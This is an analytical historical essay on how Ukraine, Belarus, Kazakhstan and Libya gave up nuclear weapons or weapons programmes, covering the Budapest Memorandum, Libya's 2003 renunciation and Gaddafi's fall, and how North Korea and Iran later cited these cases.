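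Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general in the Ukrainian parliament, was one of the few who openly wanted a nuclear deterrent, but even he thought it possible only in close cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would agree only in return for a political and military union. Ukraine would therefore have had to give up much of its independence to keep the weapons.

Whether the three states reversed the spread of nuclear weapons depends on what counts as holding one. If a holder must be able to use the weapon, the Soviet collapse created no new holders and the removals did not reduce their number. If custody is enough, Ukraine was becoming a holder by 1993, while Belarus had already returned its missiles to Russian jurisdiction. Belarus is best described as a state whose inheritance of the weapons was cut short. Ukraine gave up something closer to a latent capability,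 though an unusual one because it already had finished warheads in storage. The post-Soviet cases are therefore weaker evidence than South Africa that a state will surrender a working arsenal, but better evidence that outsiders can persuade a state not to complete one.

### Why each government agreed

Belarus asked for nothing in return, and an American negotiator compared persuading it to "kicking open an open door". The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, just across the border in Ukraine, had contaminated about a fifth of Belarus, and Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist, had entered politics through the campaign for the victims. The Belarusian parliament had declared the aim of a nuclear-free Belarus in 1990, before independence. In February 1993 it became the first of the three countries' parliaments to vote to join the NPT.

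Yet Belarus was the last of the three to give up its warheads. Alexander Lukashenko, elected president in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia, halted the withdrawal in July 1995 with 18 missiles still in the country. He did not want nuclear weapons for Belarus itself, but he was happy to have Russian ones nearby. He called the decision to send the missiles away a political mistake because, he said, the two countries would soon unite. Russia's defence minister had to travel to Minsk to restart the transfers.

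Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, tried to bargain. His country had been the main Soviet test site, with about 456 explosions, and the damage had led to a large protest movement. But the tests also gave him a legal argument, because the first was in 1949, well before the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. In early 1992 his government therefore claimed that Kazakhstan was a "temporary" nuclear state. The United States replied that the treaty had no such category.

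In May 1992 Nazarbayev gave up the claim. Kazakhstan had just signed a defence treaty with Russia, which he presented at home as its best protection, and he was about to sign an oil agreement with the American company Chevron. He made one last proposal, that Russia keep some of its own missiles in Kazakhstan. The NPT would have allowed this, just as it allows the United States to station weapons in allied countries, but Washington wanted every warhead out while it could still get them. Kazakhstan then delayed its vote on the NPT until December 1993, partly to make sure it received whatever Ukraine won.

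Kazakhstan also had weapons material outside the warheads. In 1994, in Project Sapphire, the United States secretly removed about 500 kg of HEU from a metallurgical plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk. If enriched to 90 percent, that would be about 18 significant quantities. South Africa kept its HEU after dismantling its bombs, so the reversal in Kazakhstan was more complete in this respect, although Kazakhstan had never built a bomb.

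The memory of Chernobyl was strong in Ukraine too, but the independence movement also had a strategic reason to reject nuclear weapons. As long as Moscow commanded missiles on Ukrainian soil, it would have a claim on Ukrainian officers and policy. The movement therefore saw removing the warheads as a way to separate from Russia. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped to draft the 1990 declaration of sovereignty, said that "by being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence".

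After independence, Ukraine quarrelled with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and the same politicians began to see the warheads as something to trade. American diplomacy probably encouraged this view. Budjeryn reports that post-Soviet leaders were amazed when Western delegations asked about nuclear weapons before anything else, and that some concluded the weapons were worth keeping for the attention they brought. Pifer, who was on the American side, concedes that this fixation may have made the weapons more valuable as a bargaining chip.

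### The terms of the bargain

**The Lisbon Protocol.** In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty to cut their strategic weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving many of the missiles to be cut in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had not signed. Russia wanted to take over the treaty alone, but the other three could have refused entry to American inspectors, so the United States had to include them. However, admitting them to a treaty between nuclear powers might have implied that they were nuclear powers too.

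The protocol, signed in Lisbon on 23 May 1992, dealt with this with two commitments. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took on the Soviet Union's START obligations as its successor states. In Article V, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". START required only reductions, so the United States asked the three leaders for letters promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years. The protocol did not specify who owned the warheads in the meantime.

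Ukraine claimed that it owned the components of the warheads, even though it did not intend to possess nuclear weapons. Russia objected that the NPT did not provide for a non-nuclear state that owned warheads. The claim was partly about status and partly about money, since an owner can ask for payment. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament voted 226 to 15 to adopt a foreign policy doctrine that asserted ownership.

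A summit between Kravchuk and Yeltsin in September 1993 collapsed over the word "all" in the Russian draft, which required Ukraine to transfer all its warheads within two years. The Ukrainians wanted to transfer only those covered by START, which they read as excluding the 46 SS-24s and so up to 460 warheads. In November the Ukrainian parliament approved START but rejected Article V, and offered to reconsider in return for compensation and security guarantees.

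**The Trilateral Statement.** The United States then joined the talks, and the presidents of the three countries signed an agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under the annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), the first exchange would take place within ten months. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine would also remove the warheads from all its SS-24 missiles, and its representatives would watch the dismantling in Russia. Because both countries would make deliveries over the same period, neither had to deliver everything first and trust the other to follow.

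The fuel compensated Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads. Russia would dilute the highly enriched uranium, deduct its costs from the value and return the rest as fuel rods. The two sides could agree on the amount because some Ukrainian scientists had held Soviet security clearances and knew how much material each type of warhead contained. In a secret part of the deal, Russia also agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads that had already left the country.

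Much of the money came from the United States, which had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use in American reactors. It advanced Russia $60 million from that contract to start the exchange, and over the next twenty years it paid a total of about $17 billion, or $34 million per tonne. A Deseret News report from the time, *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*, put Ukraine's prospective share at $1 billion for an estimated 1,800 warheads. At $34 million per tonne, that would correspond to about 29 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or roughly a thousand significant quantities, which is a crude estimate of how much bomb material left the country with the warheads.

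In the statement, the United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling silos, missiles and bombers, under a programme that senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had started in 1991. It had at first refused to release such money until the Ukrainian parliament approved the treaties, but in June 1993 it decided to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off missiles, a step that itself reduced the danger.

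The transfers kept to the schedule. Yeltsin had told his fellow presidents in Moscow that all the warheads would leave Ukraine within 28½ months. Ukraine had sent 307 strategic warheads by July 1994, and the last shipment left in May 1996, as that period was ending. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001. It also gave Russia some of its strategic bombers to pay off debts. Since 2022, Russia has used bombers of the same types to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities.

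### Assurances and guarantees

Ukraine still had to join the NPT, and its leaders wanted the security promises from Moscow in a separate document that all the presidents would sign. The parliament voted to join on 16 November 1994. On 5 December, in Budapest, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. It has six short paragraphs. In them, Russia, Britain and the United States undertake to:

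1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against its territory or political independence;
3. refrain from economic coercion;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons;
5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies;
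6. consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments.

American lawyers used "guarantee" to mean a commitment to defend another state, like the one between NATO members. The Budapest Memorandum contains no such commitment. In its first three paragraphs and its fifth, the signatories promise not to harm Ukraine. The fourth requires them to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only if nuclear weapons are involved. If one signatory invades with conventional forces, the memorandum requires the others only to consult.

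American officials intended this. James Baker, the secretary of state until August 1992, agreed to offer assurances only if they repeated existing promises. His staff took them from the NPT, the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states had agreed to respect one another's borders. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that needed Senate approval. State Department lawyers checked the wording to keep the commitments political, and officials were careful to say "assurances".

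But the Russian and Ukrainian versions, which are equally valid, use words that mean "guarantees". Newspapers have also used this language. Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* quotes a 1994 report in a Hungarian daily that the three powers had given Kyiv "security guarantees". The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) still describes agreements that "would guarantee" the country's sovereignty. The choice of noun probably made little practical difference, since the commitments are the same in every language.

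The Budapest Memorandum also omitted the Trilateral Statement's clause recognising that borders can change only by peaceful and consensual means. On borders, it kept only the promise to respect existing ones.

Ukraine's leaders knew that the promises were weak. Before it disarmed, Ukraine stated in the law by which it joined the NPT that it would regard force or economic coercion by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances" that jeopardised its supreme interests. Under the treaty, such circumstances are grounds for withdrawal.

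### Whether Ukraine should have kept them

In the summer of 1993, while the outcome was still open, *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing essays. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argued that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent against Russia, because its conventional forces could not defend it and no Western state would guarantee its security. Steven Miller of Harvard replied that a Ukrainian nuclear force would make the country less safe, because Russia would become a more determined enemy and would have a reason to strike before the force was ready.

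Some American officials had shared Mearsheimer's view. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, at first welcomed the scattering of Soviet weapons because it would weaken Moscow and strengthen its neighbours. Baker disagreed, and nobody in the administration challenged him.

Mearsheimer's argument rests on neorealism, the theory that states without a protector arm themselves as heavily as they can. Long and Grillot point out that, by this theory, Ukraine should have kept its arsenal. They argue that it disarmed because its leaders saw Ukraine as part of the community of Western democracies, expected membership to protect it, and had to give up the weapons to be admitted.

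Budjeryn's archival work supports part of this. She finds no evidence that even the leading opponents of quick disarmament, apart from a few such as Tolubko, thought of the weapons in military terms. Most wanted to delay, receive compensation, and keep some missiles as a political hedge. In a February 1993 memorandum, the foreign ministry judged that any benefits of staying nuclear were doubtful and that the country would face serious consequences abroad. Budjeryn also gives the NPT more credit than earlier writers did, because it let Washington and Moscow treat Ukraine's claim as a breach of a near-universal rule and not just a problem for themselves. She thinks Ukraine might have resisted harder and taken longer to disarm without the treaty.

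Ukraine's leaders may have wanted to join the West on principle, but they also had few alternatives. The country was nearly bankrupt and could end its hyperinflation only with large loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had the most influence. Belief in a Western future also does not explain why Ukraine spent two years bargaining over uranium and ownership of the warheads.

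### The breach of the memorandum

Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the twentieth anniversary of the Trilateral Statement, called the agreement a success for all three countries. Within weeks of that anniversary, in February and March 2014, Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum for the first time, and Russia annexed the peninsula anyway. President Vladimir Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. By that reasoning, almost any change of government could cancel a promise between states. Russia also backed a war in the eastern Donbas region, and in February 2022 it invaded the whole country.

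Russia had broken the first two commitments. The United States and Britain had kept theirs, which required little of them. In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as an international agreement. Registration strengthened Ukraine's claim that the text was more than a political statement, but it added no duty to send troops.

Mearsheimer correctly foresaw the Russian threat and the lack of a Western guarantee, but keeping the warheads would not necessarily have prevented the invasions. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years, so most would have been useless by 2014, as would the missiles that carried them. Only a new arsenal could have deterred Russia by then, and Ukraine would have had to build it while poor, isolated and next to a nuclear power that regarded the Soviet warheads as its own property. The invasions are not evidence against Miller's main objection,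 which was that Ukraine would be weak during that period.

A more persuasive criticism is that Ukraine could have got better terms. Its hard bargaining did win fuel, money and payment for weapons it had already given up. But both American administrations refused throughout to give a security guarantee, and by late 1994 Ukraine needed loans more than Washington needed it to give up the remaining warheads. More troops or earlier membership of a Western alliance might have protected Ukraine better than any wording it could have obtained in Budapest.

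Högklint takes a harsher view. He writes that Ukraine received "little more than a soft promise of security", and that the invasions showed nuclear weapons to be the only certain protection as well as a means of aggression. His point about aggression is well supported, since fear of Russia's arsenal limited what Western governments were willing to do for Ukraine. But his claim about protection goes too far. Most states without nuclear weapons have not been invaded, and a small or unfinished arsenal can itself invite attack. Even so, a government deciding whether to disarm may well draw Högklint's lesson.

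In Ukraine, regret about giving up the warheads has become part of the argument for NATO membership. The Kyiv Independent wrote in 2024 that the decision "still haunts Kyiv today". In a February 2025 interview, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked what would protect Ukraine if membership took years, and named nuclear weapons as one possible answer. Such remarks are probably meant to pressure allies, much as talk of keeping the SS-24s was in 1993. Ukraine remains a party to the NPT and has not invoked the grounds for withdrawal that it wrote into its accession law.

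### Russian weapons return to Belarus

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Belarus had removed the commitment to be nuclear-free from its constitution in 2022. Its president was still Lukashenko, who in 1995 had called the original withdrawal a mistake.

Russia says it keeps control of the weapons, as the United States does with its own in Europe. If so, Belarus is in much the same position as in 1992, with Russian-controlled warheads on its soil that it cannot launch. If the departure of the last missiles in 1996 counts as a reversal, the arrival of weapons in 2023 should count as renewed proliferation. Under the stricter definition, which requires a holder to be able to use the weapon, neither event changed the number of holders.

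Returning nuclear weapons to Belarus was easy because the country had given up only their presence on its territory. Russia still had nuclear weapons, the Russian and Belarusian armies worked closely together, and the commitment to stay nuclear-free depended on the politics of a single government. Ukraine and Kazakhstan have no Russian nuclear weapons today, and their governments have had their own reasons to keep them out. Ukraine regards Russia as the enemy. Kazakhstan remained Russia's ally but made disarmament part of its foreign policy, and in 2006 it led the creation of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia.

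## How Libya renounced its weapons programme, and what others learned from it

Unlike the states left with Soviet warheads, which had finished weapons they could not launch, Libya in 2003 had no bomb. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had spent decades buying equipment to make one, but the country had never enriched any uranium and had few people who could make the equipment work. On 19 December that year, Libya announced that it would give up the programme. Less than eight years later, rebels backed by NATO aircraft killed Gaddafi, and people have argued ever since about whether he should have kept the programme.

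### What Libya had bought

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter on Libya in a book about coercion, his representatives approached China, Pakistan and India in the 1970s, and all three refused. Libya then bought materials and equipment that it lacked the skills to use. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. In 1986 it acquired a Japanese plant for processing uranium, which arrived in modules without assembly instructions and stayed in storage for about twelve years. Earlier, IAEA experts helping with civilian research had found expensive equipment idle because Libya lacked trained staff.

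The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan offered a way round this shortage. His network sold centrifuges together with designs, installation and training. The know-how came from a single source, but the network contracted out the manufacturing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes suppliers in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa. Khan first met Libyan officials in January 1984, but they made no deal. Libya told the IAEA that it had found the project too demanding, whereas *They Will Laugh at Us* says that Khan turned the Libyans down because they could not have managed it.

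Libya's larger purchases began in 1997, with 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for another 200. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a better model, and it later ordered 10,000 of that model, with everything needed to run them. A working plant of that size could have made enough HEU for several bombs a year. Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million. Parts began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but without any rotors, the thin spinning tubes that are among the hardest parts of a centrifuge to make. Libya had started linking the older machines together, but in April 2002 it decided to move them for security reasons. It told the IAEA that it had never put uranium into any of them.

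The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. If this was natural uranium, it contained less than 10 kg of uranium-235, under half a significant quantity. The ore concentrate from Niger contained more than ten tonnes of uranium-235, but Libya could not convert the concentrate to hexafluoride, because the Japanese plant was not designed to make it and had never run.

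In 2004 the Arms Control Association reported intelligence suggesting that the hexafluoride came from Pakistan, and uncorroborated information that it came from North Korea. Kelley, who inspected both South Africa's and Libya's weapons work for the IAEA, says that one cylinder came from North Korea and contained Pakistani uranium. If he is right, North Korea had supplied the programme whose fate it later cited as a warning.

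In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya also obtained drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb. Its officials said they had never studied them, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components. Libya did have chemical weapons, including about 25 tons of mustard agent and smaller amounts of nerve agent, along with munitions to deliver them.

Some observers thought Washington had oversold its success. The Independent's *White House 'exaggerated extent of WMD breakthrough'* described the dispute that followed when officials displayed what they said were 4,000 Libyan centrifuges at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, thinks the project was closer to a plan than a programme. *They Will Laugh at Us* disputes this, arguing that Gaddafi believed in the project and kept paying for it, and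 that in 2003 Libyan leaders thought they were only a few years from a bomb.

Libya may have seriously wanted a bomb but been unable to make one. That inability mattered more to reversing the programme than its ambition did, because Libya, unlike South Africa, had bought almost everything and would have had to buy it again to restart.

### Nine months of secret talks

William Tobey, who was on the US National Security Council staff during the negotiations, later interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials about them. His *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) dates their start to 20 March 2003, the day the invasion of Iraq began. A senior British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's foreign intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, who wanted to "clear the air" about the country's weapons. President George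 W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, assigned the talks to their intelligence services, which could deny that the talks had taken place if they failed.

For six months the two sides could not agree on who should move first. The Libyans asked for a sign of good faith and for non-aggression pacts. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the American side, would offer nothing until the United States could verify what Libya had done. In September Gaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. Gaddafi became angry at the idea of inspections but said "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

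The CIA had been penetrating Khan's network for years and knew that a German-flagged ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Germany and Italy consented to diverting the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where on 3 October officials removed five containers labelled as used machine parts. Four days later a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment, and let a team of American and British experts into the country on 19 October.

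The Libyans withheld a lot during this first visit. In November Kappes and his British colleague confronted them with more evidence, including a recording of Khan, and during a second visit in December the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that Libya usually confessed only to what the other side already knew, because it feared that new admissions would be used to punish it. The bomb drawings may be an exception, since Kelley says that Western intelligence did not know about them until Libya declared them.

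On 16 December negotiators met in London to agree on a public statement. The Libyan draft did not mention that the country had any banned weapons, and the negotiators took six hours to agree that the statement would explicitly cover each type. Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later, and on 19 December Libya's foreign minister made the announcement. DeSutter (2004), in *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, told the US Senate that Libya had acknowledged showing foreign experts its "substances, equipment and programs".

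Insisting on a public admission seems to have made the later work easier. Donald Mahley, who led the removal operation, recalled that Libyan officials took his teams almost everywhere they asked to go, usually quickly, because Libya's leadership had ordered it. UN inspectors in Iraq had often struggled to get the same access.

### What left Libya and what stayed

According to *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014), an American C-17 cargo plane landed at a former US air base in Libya on the evening of 25 January 2004 and took away the most sensitive equipment. The material flown to Oak Ridge weighed more than 55,000 pounds, or about 25 tonnes, according to a Senate hearing (U.S. Congress, 2004).

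The heavier goods went by sea, and sources differ on their weight. Arab News (2004) quoted a White House spokesman as saying that a ship had left on 6 March with 500 tons, including all the known remaining nuclear equipment. Scoop's *Completion of Verification Work in Libya* reproduces a later American statement that gives the weight as more than 1,000 metric tons, including missiles and their launchers.

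| What Libya had | Quantity | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Flown to the United States in January 2004 |
| Centrifuge parts | Enough for thousands of machines | Most sensitive parts flown out in January, the rest shipped in March |
| Special steel for centrifuges | 38 tons | Shipped out in March |
| Uranium processing plant | One, in modules | Shipped out in March |
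| Bomb drawings and instructions | One set | Sent to the United States for safekeeping |
| Unused HEU reactor fuel | More than 15 kg | Returned to Russia, which had supplied it |
| Unfilled chemical munitions | More than 3,000 | Destroyed in Libya in early 2004 |
| Bulk chemical agents | More than 25 tons | Moved to a remote store, with about half destroyed almost a decade later |
| Uranium ore concentrate | 2,263 tonnes imported | Stayed in Libya under IAEA safeguards |

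Libya briefed the head of the IAEA the day after its announcement and asked the agency to check its account. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. Such a finding can lead to action by the UN Security Council, but the board rewarded Libya's confession with leniency. Its resolution, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), reported the breach "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting it.

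The search for weapons work was small. Kelley and a French colleague spent about 30 working days between them in Libya and visited about 20 sites. They had one day with the bomb drawings before handing them over. Their hosts agreed to almost every request except those for government and financial documents, which Kelley thinks might have exposed corruption. He says cooperation stopped quickly once the United States and Britain were satisfied and sanctions were lifted.

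The IAEA's 2008 report is more favourable and credits Libya with giving prompt and unrestricted access. But it describes Libya's account only as "not inconsistent" with the agency's findings, a phrase the agency uses when it lacks the information to confirm what a state has told it. By 2018 the agency had concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material.

Libya's chemical declaration was incomplete. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the interim government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. The American and British teams had missed them despite their wide access.

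Some equipment useful for making nuclear weapons also stayed in Libya because it had ordinary uses. Libya's missile factories had vacuum induction furnaces, which can melt uranium for a bomb. Kelley reports that the IAEA soon stopped inspecting these factories because they did not handle nuclear material.

The Khan network's knowledge was harder to remove than its goods. Police and intelligence services made arrests on three continents, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. But the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including bomb designs, existed in electronic form. The agency took the drawings from Libya but could not establish who else had copies.

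### Why Gaddafi agreed

Economic hardship gave Gaddafi a reason to want a deal. The Congressional Research Service (2004) wrote that long-standing sanctions had limited oil exports and held back the economy. In 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics* (Ndzana Ndzana, 2024), a thesis comparing Libya with Iran and South Africa, finds that domestic politics strongly affects how well foreign pressure works. Gaddafi had survived an attempted coup in 1993, and better living standards would have made him safer. But sanctions alone do not explain the timing, because he revived the nuclear programme in 1995 and placed his largest order while sanctions were still hurting the country.

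The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision. During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya had made its announcement five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. But the capture cannot have been the cause, because Libya had admitted to its programme by 12 December, the day before Saddam was caught. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, seeing the captured Saddam on television made Gaddafi hesitate, and only Blair's call persuaded him to go ahead.

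The invasion of Iraq itself is harder to dismiss, and Kelley and many others see it as decisive. Libya approached the British just as American and British troops were about to attack Iraq, another Arab state, over its supposed weapons. But Libya had tried to offer up its programme before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992, and had begun secret talks with the United States and Britain in 1999. The war probably made its existing interest in giving up the programme more urgent.

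The *BBC China* seizure helps explain why Libya began to tell the truth, but not why it opened the talks, since Libya had made its approach more than six months earlier. No foreign experts had seen the programme before the seizure, and a team arrived 16 days after it. The seizure also made the programme less valuable, because it showed Gaddafi that his enemies were watching his main supplier. Tobey gives intelligence much of the credit, though his article appeared in the CIA's journal and relies heavily on the memoirs of the agency's former director.

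*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that threats against Libya had been credible for years, but that Libya lacked assurance, a reason to believe that giving in would end the punishment. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush sent word through the Algerian president that Libya must get rid of its weapons or he would destroy them. Gaddafi responded by offering help against terrorism and buying more centrifuges. He could not tell whether the Americans wanted to disarm him or remove him from power.

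Several things made the promise more believable. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their two main complaints. They offered to lift UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions remained tied to Libya's weapons. Libya could then settle one issue without conceding the other. In 2003 secrecy kept American officials who opposed any deal with Gaddafi, such as John Bolton, out of the talks. Saif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the ship's seizure had convinced his father that Washington did not want to humiliate him.

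The weakness of this account is that assurance is hard to measure except by its results. Gaddafi never received the non-aggression pact he had asked for, and the promises he accepted in December were not obviously much stronger than those he had doubted in the spring. He may have believed them more, or decided he had no better choices left.

### The commitment problem

Gaddafi had good reason for his doubts. A holder that disarms gives up its bargaining power at once, while the other side provides trade, recognition and restraint in return over many years. If the other side later wants to stop providing them, the holder has no leverage left to prevent it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when the promise is honest, because the leaders who make it cannot bind their successors. Greater threats can also make the problem worse, since a state strong enough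 to frighten a holder into disarming is strong enough to attack it afterwards.

Disarming makes sense for a ruler if

yearly benefit > (yearly risk after disarming − yearly risk with the programme) × loss,

where the risk is that of being overthrown. Suppose that trade and recognition are worth 1 a year to him and that losing power would cost him 100. If disarming raises the yearly risk from 2% to 5%, the right-hand side is 3, and he should refuse. If the programme itself invites attack, so that keeping it carries a 5% risk and giving it up a 2% risk, he should disarm even for no benefit at all. In 2003, with American troops in Baghdad, Gaddafi may well have thought that his programme made him less safe.

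It was hard for Gaddafi to estimate these risks far into the future. Even if he judged them correctly for 2003, a yearly risk of 5% after disarming would amount to about 34% over eight years.

Two sides can reduce the problem by exchanging in instalments, as Ukraine and Russia did with warheads and reactor fuel. Libya had much less protection of this kind. Its most important nuclear equipment was gone within six weeks of the first flight. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004 but kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006. Libya also had no document like the Budapest Memorandum, which was itself weak.

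A state that agrees to disarm can also break its word. Libya became less cooperative after sanctions were lifted and kept chemical weapons it had promised to give up. The United States and Britain had guarded against this in the nuclear part of the deal by removing the equipment first, which left Libya with most of the remaining risk.

### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011 an uprising began in eastern Libya. When Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, the main rebel city, the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and French, British and American forces began bombing on 19 March. NATO soon took over the campaign. On 20 October its aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

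Whether this broke the bargain depends on what Libya had been promised. Bush had offered a return to the "community of nations" but no further concessions. Nobody had promised not to intervene if Gaddafi attacked his own people. But William Burns, the American diplomat who handled the talks in 2001, had told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in regime change. In April 2011 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. By then Bush and Blair had left office, and France, which had pressed hard for intervention, had taken no part in the 2003 talks.

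Western governments intervened against Gaddafi in response to a revolt that hardly anyone had predicted. They had not disarmed him in 2003 so that they could overthrow him later. The case therefore illustrates the commitment problem better than a deliberate trick would have. The promise failed because circumstances and leaders changed, and no negotiator could have ruled that out.

It is less clear that keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi. A working nuclear weapon probably would have made Western governments much more cautious. But in 2003 Libya still lacked rotors, enriched uranium and weapon designers, and its supplier was about to collapse. An exposed programme might also have been attacked. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Gaddafi still had chemical weapons in 2011, including tons of mustard agent and hundreds of filled munitions, but they did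 not deter his opponents.

### Whether others learned to keep their weapons

In March 2011, a few days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media named Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes.

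These statements are poor evidence that Libya changed what North Korea did. North Korea had left the NPT in 2003 and tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 intervention in Libya cannot explain why it acquired them. It had also already drawn much the same lesson from Iraq. In April 2003 its foreign ministry said the war there showed that disarming through inspections led to an attack instead of preventing one. A government that already wants to keep its weapons has good reason to cite Libya, because the example makes its refusal sound defensive.

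The Libyan example visibly affected diplomacy in 2018. John Bolton, a former Bush administration official who had become President Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament. A North Korean vice foreign minister called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with a country that had barely started developing nuclear weapons. After further angry statements, Trump cancelled a planned summit with Kim Jong Un, but then held it in June. North Korea refused to hand over everything first. But it had been asking for step-by-step exchanges since at least 2005, so the Libyan example may only have strengthened its existing position.

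In 2013, two years after Gaddafi's death, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material and let other countries remove it, under the threat of American air strikes. International inspectors later found that the declaration was incomplete and that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. Gaddafi's death evidently did not persuade the Syrian government to refuse every deal. It may have persuaded the government to keep something back, but Gaddafi had done that too, so the government need not have learned it from his death.

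### Iran's enriched uranium in 2026

Iran also bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network, but it learned to build and run the machines itself. Before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have been unable to establish how much survived or where it is.

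On 18 June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war that had begun in February. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) called it a flawed but welcome step and noted that it did not in itself block Iran's routes to a bomb. The memorandum left the nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions to 60 days of talks, which ended on 17 August without an agreement.

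In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, again refused to let any enriched uranium leave the country, and said that Iran had told Russia, a possible destination, of this decision. Ya Libnan's *Iran won't allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026) refers to a directive from the supreme leader on this. Later that month, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that contacts had stalled over the stockpile.

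The position had hardened further by early December. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the supreme leader had not authorised any nuclear talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). He also said that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran, and that Iran was not considering giving them access to the bombed sites.

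Iranian leaders have used Libya as a warning too. In March 2011 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West and contrasted Libya's position with Iran's. Yet in 2015 Khamenei's government accepted limits on its own programme, and that December it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Gaddafi's death had therefore not stopped Iran from sending uranium abroad, even when the memory was fresher. Iran kept its centrifuges under the 2015 agreement, which is consistent with having learned from Libya to keep the means to start again. But it had insisted on enrichment well before 2011, so Libya may not be the reason.

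Iran's own experience since 2015 explains its present refusal better than Libya's example does, because it gave Iranian officials direct reasons to doubt American promises. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026 while negotiations were under way.

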